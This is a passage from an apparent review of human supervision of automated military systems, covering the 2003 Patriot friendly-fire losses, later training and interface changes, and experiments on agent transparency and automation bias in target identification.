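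Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported less than a minute, with the crew monitoring up to 50 tracks. The article in The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may be measured from different events. The Ministry's figure is the most credible for the decision itself, because the board had witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. A minute is enough for one or two quick checks if the crew know which ones to make.

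The board found contributory failures in almost every part of the operation:

- **Classification.** The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter, given what Iraq was known to have.
- **Training.** The crew were fully trained, but on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.
- **Doctrine.** The rules of engagement did too little to protect a misclassified aircraft, and the planners of the return route had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were.

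The board did not list the display as a cause. US Central Command found that the crew had acted within existing procedures and blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings that the crew complied reflect badly on the procedures, because the crew could follow them correctly without ever having a reason to doubt the label.

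### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. This precaution failed on 2 April, as Hawley described in 2017.

Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to steer at the end of its flight. With no missile to find, it locked on to a nearby F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

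The director either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. Of the two losses, this one is the stronger reason to change the interface. The order sounded preparatory but was in effect an order to fire, and a warning of this before the launchers changed status might have prevented the loss. Hawley does not describe what the director's screen showed about the batteries' mode, so the information may have been missing or the director may have overlooked it.

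Central Command concluded instead that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary gave no further detail, although Central Command had taken more than 20 months to release the report, according to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. The discrepancy affects the remedy, because better IFF might have saved a jet that the software had mistaken for a missile, but a phantom track has no transponder to answer a query.

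An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Neither his account nor the press reports describe that evidence or how long the director had to act on it, so it is hard to say who is right.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but the procedure was often too slow to stop a ballistic missile, though no more came.

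American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The crews' error interception rate cannot be calculated from these figures alone, because neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board reports the number of false tracks on which crews held their fire.

### What the Army's specialists examined

The Army set up its human systems integration programme, MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), in the mid-1980s. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, the Army official who represented the system's users asked Hawley how the problems his team was describing had gone unnoticed during 20 years of MANPRINT work. Hawley's team went back through the assessments and test reports to find out.

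They found that specialists had mostly checked controls, display features and symbols of the kind covered by the military's human engineering standard. The specialists had also asked panels of experienced users for their opinions. Hawley sees nothing wrong with either method, but as upgrades kept moving work from the operator to the software, the specialists went on assessing Patriot as if people still controlled it by hand. In Hawley's words, his profession had "missed the elephants in the middle of the room". One was that crews were losing the ability to supervise the system effectively, and the other was that supervising it required more expertise. The Patriot documents did not mention the Vincennes, which human-factors researchers had discussed widely.

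Patriot's developers assumed that automation would remove many of the human errors seen in earlier air defences and reduce the need for training. They therefore paid little attention to which tasks the automation left to people, whether people could do them, or how reliably crew and machine would work together. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. The developers expected operators to compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. A suitable test would have fed false tracks to trained crews and counted how many they stopped.

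Some warning signs reached the test reports. Members of the development team usually dismissed them as training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed. The Army's procedures made such problems easy to dismiss. When a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan before the Army would release the equipment. For training faults, evaluators could inform the commands responsible but could not require a plan. The Army also classed soldier performance as a support matter, separate from system performance.

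Hawley concedes that some specialists may have noticed the larger problems, since he can show only that the documents contain no discussion of them. He says his early studies supported keeping automatic mode off against aircraft, advice the Army at first followed. In 1992 he put his concerns in a working paper and urged Patriot's developers to be cautious, without success. An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how specific the original warning was.

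### Supervisors without training for the job

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces how the operator's work changed. Anti-aircraft gunners fired at whatever threatened them. From the 1950s, missiles cost too much to use this way, so commanders had to choose which unit should engage which target. Later, a computer system called Missile Minder could recommend the choice and, if operators let it, issue the commands. Patriot put some of this decision-making logic into the weapon itself.

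A series of upgrades gradually turned Patriot operators into supervisors, but the Army never redesigned the job around the new role. It taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up their equipment, by drilling routines. Units certified crews who performed the routines well and often gave key posts in the control van to inexperienced soldiers. After 1991 the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Its board of inquiry into the 2003 losses called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

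In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe the operator's role as a Catch-22, because the Army expects people to correct a machine that it installed to outperform them. Air defence policy requires "positive human control" over firing, which they take to mean that a soldier must decide by conscious reasoning rather than simply accept the system's recommendation. Hawley wrote in 2017 that, in practice, decision makers could treat the requirement as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in effect, whatever its official mode.

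Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, described a crew's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Drills can prepare soldiers for what they must do in that minute, but do not help them notice when the situation differs from the one they practised.

### Better displays or more expertise

The Defense Science Board listed displays among Patriot's shortfalls in 2003, along with its software, protocols and operating philosophy. These suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot was operating among thousands of friendly flights. The Board wanted operators to have more control, and expected this to require changes to software, displays and training. On this view, crews can manage a complicated system if designers show them the right information and give them points at which to intervene. The F/A-18 case supports this view, since a clear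 display of what the order to ready the launchers would do might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

According to Puscas, cognitive-systems engineers object that a simpler screen may hide complexity instead of reducing it. Patriot's missile symbol, for example, was easy to read, but it did not show the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado how broad the classification criteria were, or that they lacked the codes for one of the IFF checks. A clearer symbol would only have made the wrong label more convincing. A fuller display could have shown this information, but the crew would still have needed to know which parts mattered, with 50 tracks on the screen and a minute to decide.

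Hawley puts expertise first for this reason. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he argued that a crew needs both the technical means to follow the situation and enough knowledge to understand what they see. His team concluded that Patriot's problems lay less in individual pieces of equipment than in the whole chain of people, procedures and communications leading to a decision to fire. The Tornado case supports this conclusion, because the battery had no link to receive the air picture, and redesigning the screen would not have supplied it.

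Hawley and the Defense Science Board disagree mostly about what to fix first. The Board also wanted training in confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley wants designers to try prototypes with expert operators while a system is still easy to change, which is ordinary human-centred design. He complains that military procurement usually leaves serious evaluation until it is too late to redesign anything. His team also found that changes to the equipment kept creating new training needs. Neither Hawley nor the Board reports a trial comparing better displays with better-trained crews.

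Hawley's remedy depends on training, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for this role would be, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If even experts cannot stay vigilant through long quiet shifts, training will not be enough, which is a reason to redesign what the system does when nobody intervenes.

### What changed after 2003

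The Army did make one such change when it replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This prevents a missile from firing just because a launcher has been readied, which happened in the F/A-18 case. It would have done less to protect the Tornado because, according to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew chose to fire. Hawley gives no figures for how often crews using Weapon Safe reject a false track.

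The 2006 test did not show clearly whether the other changes worked. It covered software that the Army had written to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq, and a new battalion-level centre for firing decisions, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The Army had added the centre because it no longer thought that two people in a van should make those decisions. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". But the crews had arrived poorly trained, so the results could not separate the effects of the new design from those of their inexperience. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

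Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Pentagon's director of operational testing said much the same about a later test, in a statement Hawley quoted in 2011. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, so readers cannot tell whether such incidents had become less common.

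Training improved in some respects. Crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to confirm or challenge its classifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated deliberate practice with an operational unit. In this method, expert instructors take trainees through hard cases and give them feedback. In his 2011 article, Hawley calls the results positive but gives no scores. Units could then acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team had considered more important. As of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved soldiers to other posts before they became proficient.

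More recently, Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. They asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into an accurate picture | 5.6 |
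| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting others | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two crew members' jobs at once | 2.8 |

The top-ranked problem fits Hawley's argument. Soldiers explained that an operator may know which settings to change after an order without knowing how the change affects the system's performance. But the researchers were looking for ways to improve training, and poor display design was not among the eight problems, so the ranking cannot show whether expertise matters more than design.

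Automation bias ranked second to last, although it had been central to the laboratory's explanation of the 2003 losses. Most of the soldiers said their training now stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system. They may be right, but people who rely too much on a machine have difficulty noticing it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did, and highly experienced soldiers warned that operators could still over-rely on the system in other ways. Soldiers also disagreed about the risk of losing track of the system's mode, the kind of mistake Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case. Some thought training had dealt with it, while others said it could still cause the loss of a friendly aircraft.

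Vigilance is harder to train, because operators work shifts of 12 to 24 hours on deployment and rarely monitor the system for that long at home. Evaluations often score outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided hitting a friendly aircraft. Drzymala and colleagues recommended adding standard measures of supervisory skill, because a crew can score well without supervising the software well if it makes no mistakes during the exercise.

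## Showing a drone-planning agent's reasoning to its operator

Patriot's screens showed crews what the software had concluded but not why. In the 2010s the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley had studied the 2003 shootdowns, tested whether people catch more machine errors when a display gives reasons. In these tests, which used a different task from Patriot's, one person directed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a planning agent, software that monitors a situation and plans how to reach a goal. The researchers deliberately made some of the agent's recommendations wrong and counted how often people rejected them. These experiments therefore come much closer to measuring the error interception rate than the TADMUS trial or the Army's tests of Patriot did.

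### From a command to a plan

Much of this work was part of IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, a joint project of three US armed services. (A UxV is an uncrewed vehicle of any type.) *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the project's scenario, in which an operator defends a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and responds to events such as a suspicious approach to the shore.

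The operator starts by calling a play, a ready-made template for a common manoeuvre, or by accepting one the system suggests. The planner then chooses from the available vehicles and sensors and works out routes. Graphics compare its preferred plan with the alternatives on measures such as fuel use and time to target. The operator can accept the preferred plan, adjust it or pick another. Once the vehicles set off, machine-learning software tracks their progress.

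In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues expected plays to keep the operator's workload down, because a short spoken command could set several vehicles moving. But the operator then has to judge a plan she did not make. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's internal processing is opaque to her, though she can compare its results. The reasons on her screen are a summary. The designers chose what it includes, and it may leave out something that influenced the plan.

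### The three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which describes what such a summary should contain. Its levels roughly follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 shows what the agent predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is.

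Suppose an unidentified boat is heading for the base's fuel pier in fog, and the operator calls a play to inspect it. Each level would add something to the display:

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal, state and proposed action | Goal: identify the boat. Plan A (recommended): send uncrewed patrol boat 2, now at the north dock with 70% fuel, along the marked route. Plan B: send aerial drone 1. |
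| 2. Reasoning | The drone is faster, but fog blocks its camera's view of the water. Patrol boat 2 can get close enough to read the hull number. Identification counts for more than speed in this play. |
| 3. Prediction and uncertainty | Patrol boat 2 should intercept in six minutes, two minutes before the other boat reaches the pier. It is uncertain how much the fog will slow it. The weather report is 50 minutes old. |

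If the fog has since lifted, plan B may be better. An operator who sees only level 1 has little reason to suspect this. Level 2 shows her that the recommendation depends on fog, and level 3 shows that the weather report is old enough to be worth checking. But if divers are working under the pier and the planner has no record of them, the recommendation will look sound at all three levels. She can catch that error only if she knows about the divers from another source.

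Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate kinds of information, so a display does not always need all three. They suggest that in an urgent situation, the proposed action and its predicted outcome might be enough. A review for Australia's defence research organisation, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), pointed out that nobody had tested this.

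The model's aim is calibrated trust, so Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise whenever transparency does.

### Counting the wrong plans that people reject

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played the operator in a simplified version of IMPACT and worked through 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. In each mission, the agent recommended plan A, with plan B as its second choice. Participants also monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant to the decision. Plan A was right in 63% of missions and plan B in the rest, so each participant saw about three wrong recommendations per display.

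The barest display gave only the plan. The next one added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for the different factors. The fullest display also listed uncertainties, for example that the agent could not tell how fog would affect speed. These are the rates that Bhaskara reports, with the first row worked out from the gains she gives:

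| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Response time and self-rated workload did not differ between the displays. Showing the agent's reasoning helped participants with both correct and wrong recommendations, while showing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with wrong ones. These results are better evidence that an interface can improve oversight than anything from the TADMUS or Patriot programmes. However, Bhaskara's review omits the sample size and whether any participants were military, so it gives no basis for applying the percentages to trained operators.

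The agent's high error rate also matters. With the fullest display, participants chose the right plan in about 86% of missions, compared with 63% for someone who always accepted plan A. If the agent had been wrong only 5% of the time and participants had kept the same habits, they would have been right about 89% of the time. That is worse than the 95% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation, because they would still have rejected 11% of the agent's correct plans. In practice, people would probably reject fewer of a reliable agent's recommendations, but they might then also catch fewer of its errors.

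The experiment also made checking easier than it would be on a mission. According to Bhaskara, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real planner may recommend a bad plan because its data are wrong, and then the reasons on the screen will be wrong too. A false statement that fog is blocking the drone's camera could make a bad plan more convincing than it would be with no explanation.

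Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2016 that separated predictions from uncertainty. The first of three displays showed the plan and its reasoning, the second added predicted outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. It did this by showing something the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead, such as that a search would be quick. Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty improved performance, most clearly by helping people reject wrong plans, with a similar trend for accepting correct ones. But Bhaskara notes that the original paper left out the statistics needed to tell whether these differences could be due to chance. In a 2020 paper, Stowers and colleagues also reported more accurate decisions, without slower responses or a higher workload.

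*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes the design and evaluation of an interface based on the model, reports that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. A design team that relied on usability ratings might therefore have removed the element that most helped people reject wrong plans.

### More information or a better arrangement

These experiments cannot show whether people benefited from the extra facts or from how the screen presented them, because each fuller display changed both. In Mercado's experiment, for instance, the display that added the reasons also added a new graphic, so either could have produced the gain.

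Chen and colleagues describe several ways to rearrange information without adding much to it. For example, Kilgore and Voshell suggested drawing a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive, and more solid the better its equipment suits the task. In the base-defence example, the drone would appear large but faint, and the patrol boat smaller but solid. The operator could see at a glance why the planner had passed over the faster vehicle, without looking up speeds and sensors in separate menus. But another design packed five kinds of evidence about risk and trust into a single icon, and Chen and colleagues thought it had too many combinations for people to remember.

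An air-traffic study by Bass and colleagues (2013) compared formats more directly. Graphics showing the range of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than a single probability, even when the probability came with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not help significantly more. This supports arranging information carefully rather than showing more of it, although the study's displays also differed in content.

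Adding even one item to an explanation can make operators more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while RoboLeader, another of the laboratory's agents, recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and others saw both the reason and how long ago the report had come in. Those who saw the reason alone accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. All three groups accepted correct recommendations equally often, so the reason had not simply made people more likely to reject recommendations in general.

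The base-defence operator needs to know a report's age if the fog may have lifted, although Barnes and colleagues call the additional information in this experiment superfluous. Wright and colleagues thought the report's age had created ambiguity, and participants may not have known whether an hour-old report was still good. If so, the display should have shown what the age meant for the recommendation, perhaps by marking the report as out of date, rather than omitting the age.

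Two other experiments in Bhaskara's review found limits to how much information helps. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Participants understood the robot best when they could see its predictions, and seeing its uncertainties as well gave no further benefit. In Wright and colleagues' earlier route-planning task, people used more fuel when they saw predictions with the reasoning than when they saw the reasoning alone.

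### The Australian experiments

Australian researchers adapted the vehicle task and got less encouraging results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants had to choose the best vehicle for each mission, using a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They saw either a more or a less transparent version of the aid. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in a decision.

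Greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate or change workload, but people checked the advice less often. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. For oversight, the effect depends on why people checked less. Less checking is harmless if the display already contains the evidence they need. But if people check less because an explained recommendation looks more trustworthy, they will be poorly prepared when the explanation is wrong, and average accuracy would not reveal this unless such errors were common. Higher stakes led people to reject more wrong advice, but also increased checking and workload.

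In a separate 2021 experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues found that transparency made oversight worse. People became more inclined to accept the automation's advice, rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell good advice from bad.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger test, with 131 undergraduates whose average age was 20. Each completed 100 missions with each of two displays, and had up to 25 seconds per mission to accept the recommended vehicle or choose the other one. The aid was wrong a quarter of the time, so each participant saw about 25 wrong recommendations per display, compared with about three in Mercado's experiment. The less transparent display showed how much weight to give to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The more transparent one also showed how the aid made its calculations, which conditions it took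 into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

People made faster and more accurate decisions with the fuller display. They also reported a lower workload and more trust. But according to the paper, in two earlier experiments of this kind the gain had come more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and transparency had also made people more inclined to agree with the advice. One of these experiments, reported in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether transparency could protect people's decisions when they had to hurry.

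Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference to accuracy. When confidence was lower, people rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. In an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, some always disagreed with the automation when its confidence was low. Mercado's participants, by contrast, rejected more wrong plans without rejecting more good ones. Their display showed the source of the doubt, such as the effect of fog on speed, which gave them something to look into, whereas a general confidence rating can only make people more or less wary.

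### Whether transparency improves oversight

According to the 2024 paper's summary, reviews from 2020 to 2023 found that transparency can go with more accurate decisions without taking more time or adding to workload. But the 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis found that one part of the approach, displaying uncertainty, did not improve reliance in the studies it covered. Mercado's result for uncertainty looks unusually good by comparison. It may depend on how specific the uncertainties were, or on how often the agent was wrong.

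An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) supports the second explanation. They told participants how reliable the automation would be before each block of missions. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks. In the high-reliability blocks, people rejected wrong advice less often, and transparency did not prevent this. The researchers suspected that participants had stopped reading the explanations closely enough to check the advice. The other experiments are broadly consistent with this. Mercado's participants, who worked with an agent that was wrong in 37% of missions, gained most in rejecting its errors.

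This is a serious limitation, because armed forces would not field a planner that was wrong a quarter of the time. None of these experiments shows how much an explanation helps an operator who has seen hundreds of good plans in a row, which is when the lumberjack effect would be strongest.

The worry about workload has less support. Chen and colleagues had expected fuller displays to increase workload because operators would have more to read, but most of the experiments found no increase. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that transparency can bring benefits without raising workload. One exception was a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which people who saw the agent's reasoning spent longer at each checkpoint. Unchanged times and workload ratings do not show that anyone read the explanations,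 because people who skim them will not take longer or feel busier.

Trust ratings are harder to interpret. Mercado's participants trusted the agent's choices more with the fullest display than with the barest, although the agent was no more reliable. They also rejected more of its wrong plans, so the higher trust does not seem to have made them less critical. In the convoy experiment, the participants who accepted the fewest wrong recommendations tended to trust the agent least, though the differences in trust were small. They also rated the interface as less usable. An evaluation that treated higher trust as success would therefore have favoured the better display in Mercado's experiment and the worse one in the convoy experiment.

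### Choosing how much to hand over

Plays are one form of delegation interface, which lets the operator decide during a mission how much work to give the machine. As the boat approaches the pier, she could call the inspection play and leave everything else to the planner. She could also specify patrol boat 2 and let the planner find a route, or draw the route herself. Barnes and colleagues call this adjustable autonomy, and distinguish it from adaptive automation, in which the software takes over some functions when it detects an emergency or an overloaded operator and gives them back afterwards.

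Delegation can help oversight because an operator who has set the goal and some of the limits knows what the plan is meant to achieve, and can notice when it does something else. But a one-word command can have effects she does not foresee, as the tactical director's order did in the F/A-18 case. A play might carry a similar risk if she forgets which vehicles it will move or what it allows them to do. Level 3 information could help by showing her the predicted outcome before she confirms the play, which would give her a chance to spot the mistake.

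Researchers have tested delegation less carefully than transparency. In the experiments that counted correct rejections, people could accept or reject a recommendation but could not call a play, edit a plan or change how much they delegated. Mercado's simplified version of IMPACT therefore left out much of what would make the real one a delegation interface. Chen and colleagues claim that delegation is quick and easy, citing a 2012 paper by Calhoun and colleagues that presents feedback on an interface concept. Such feedback can improve a design, but it does not show how many bad plans operators would catch.

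There is more evidence on how much a machine should do when its designers fix the division of work in advance. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, set out a well-known ten-level scale from manual operation to full autonomy. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes would be roughly levels 5 and 6. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people used an automated aid to diagnose faults. The aid improved performance overall, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had used the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual work, so Manzey and colleagues recommended a medium level of automation where manual skills matter. A delegation interface would let operators choose a higher level, and they would have most reason to do so when busy.

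With adaptive automation, the operator does not make that choice at the time. Barnes and colleagues say she keeps control by agreeing before the mission when the software may take precedence. In their example of an incoming missile, she can override the system until a critical moment, after which the defences act automatically. This may be the only way to respond fast enough, but the software then takes over when the operator is most overloaded and therefore least able to notice an error in its assessment.

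## Experiments on whether people reject a wrong target identification

Participants in the planning-agent experiments chose between plans. Deciding whether an object is hostile is closer to what the Patriot crews had to do. Researchers often test this in three steps. A participant identifies the target alone, a machine agrees or disagrees, and the participant keeps or changes her answer. Researchers can then compare her two answers to see whether wrong advice led her to abandon a correct identification or good advice led her to fix a mistake.

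### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants directed a simulated drone over 12 sites, some occupied by enemy fighters and others by civilian allies. At each site, they saw a series of eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had shown. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, and identified the image again. The robot then repeated its opinion, and the participants decided whether to fire a missile.

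The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It agreed with them half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire was not a safe default.

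| | 135 students | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed, the online volunteers did worse than chance. The reversal rates combine cases where the robot was wrong with cases where it happened to be right, so they do not show how often people caught the robot's errors. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. However, people kept correct first answers more often than wrong ones, and those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

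Holbrook and colleagues varied how humanlike the machine seemed. The students worked with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projection of it, which made no difference to how often they reversed their identifications. The online volunteers each saw one of three machines. They changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9% with a box with cameras that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with the same box when it gave its verdicts only as text. The difference was statistically significant but small, and people still deferred in about two-thirds of disagreements when the machine did not behave like a human.

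Deferring is not always a mistake. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time, believes the robot is right 80% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

(0.80 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.20) ≈ 68%.

She should therefore switch. With a robot that answers at random, the chance is only 35%, and she should keep her answer. In this simple case, she should side with whoever is more accurate. The volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Most of their reversals made sense given those beliefs, but they were wrong to hold them without evidence. They also couldn't check the robot's opinion against the symbol, because it had disappeared. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a confident machine when they have only their memory to rely on,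 and is less informative about operators who can look at the evidence again.

Moral doubts about machines may not do much to stop people from accepting a wrong target identification. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the robot in the drone task mainly gave an opinion on a factual question, which symbol had appeared, and decisions to kill mostly followed from that. One sign of caution was that people who had first identified civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

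### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, Russia and China. The samples were representative, though in China and Russia they covered only urban adults. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft. They had ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

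The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether its advice was correct, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, and somewhat more often when the adviser was described as well tested. They followed the human most often among well-tested advisers, but followed the algorithm more among those still in testing. Describing an algorithm as well tested rather than still in testing changed how often people switched by less than two percentage points.

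Prior knowledge of AI mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. People with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

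That explanation is plausible, but the switching rate is a weak measure of oversight. Half the advice was correct, so someone who rarely switched may have been rejecting good advice as well as bad. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little basis for rejecting anything. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, which leaves few at the top of the scale. Knowledge of AI was also not assigned by the experiment, and it may correlate with other traits.

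One result distinguishes changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes prompted by the algorithm were corrections for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people judge when to follow it.

### The same task at West Point

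In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

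The cadets were misled less often than the public. The researchers estimated from their model that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap. As a share of all the trials analysed, including those where the advice was correct, switches to wrong advice made up 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public.

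The results for correct advice are much harder to interpret. The paper reports that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But the number of trials suggests that these figures include cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives roughly 520 trials for the whole group. The analysis includes 516, but counting only disagreements should have left far fewer. If it included all of these rounds, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

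The same problem would affect the results for wrong advice. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would count as having resisted the error, even though the final answer was wrong. Subtracting the 8.3% from 100% therefore does not give the share of AI errors that were caught. The comparison between the groups is more reliable. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, so they probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could change, yet they still switched to wrong advice less often.

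Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. More of the cadets were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years later, after AI chatbots had become common. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, AI background and practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military academy.

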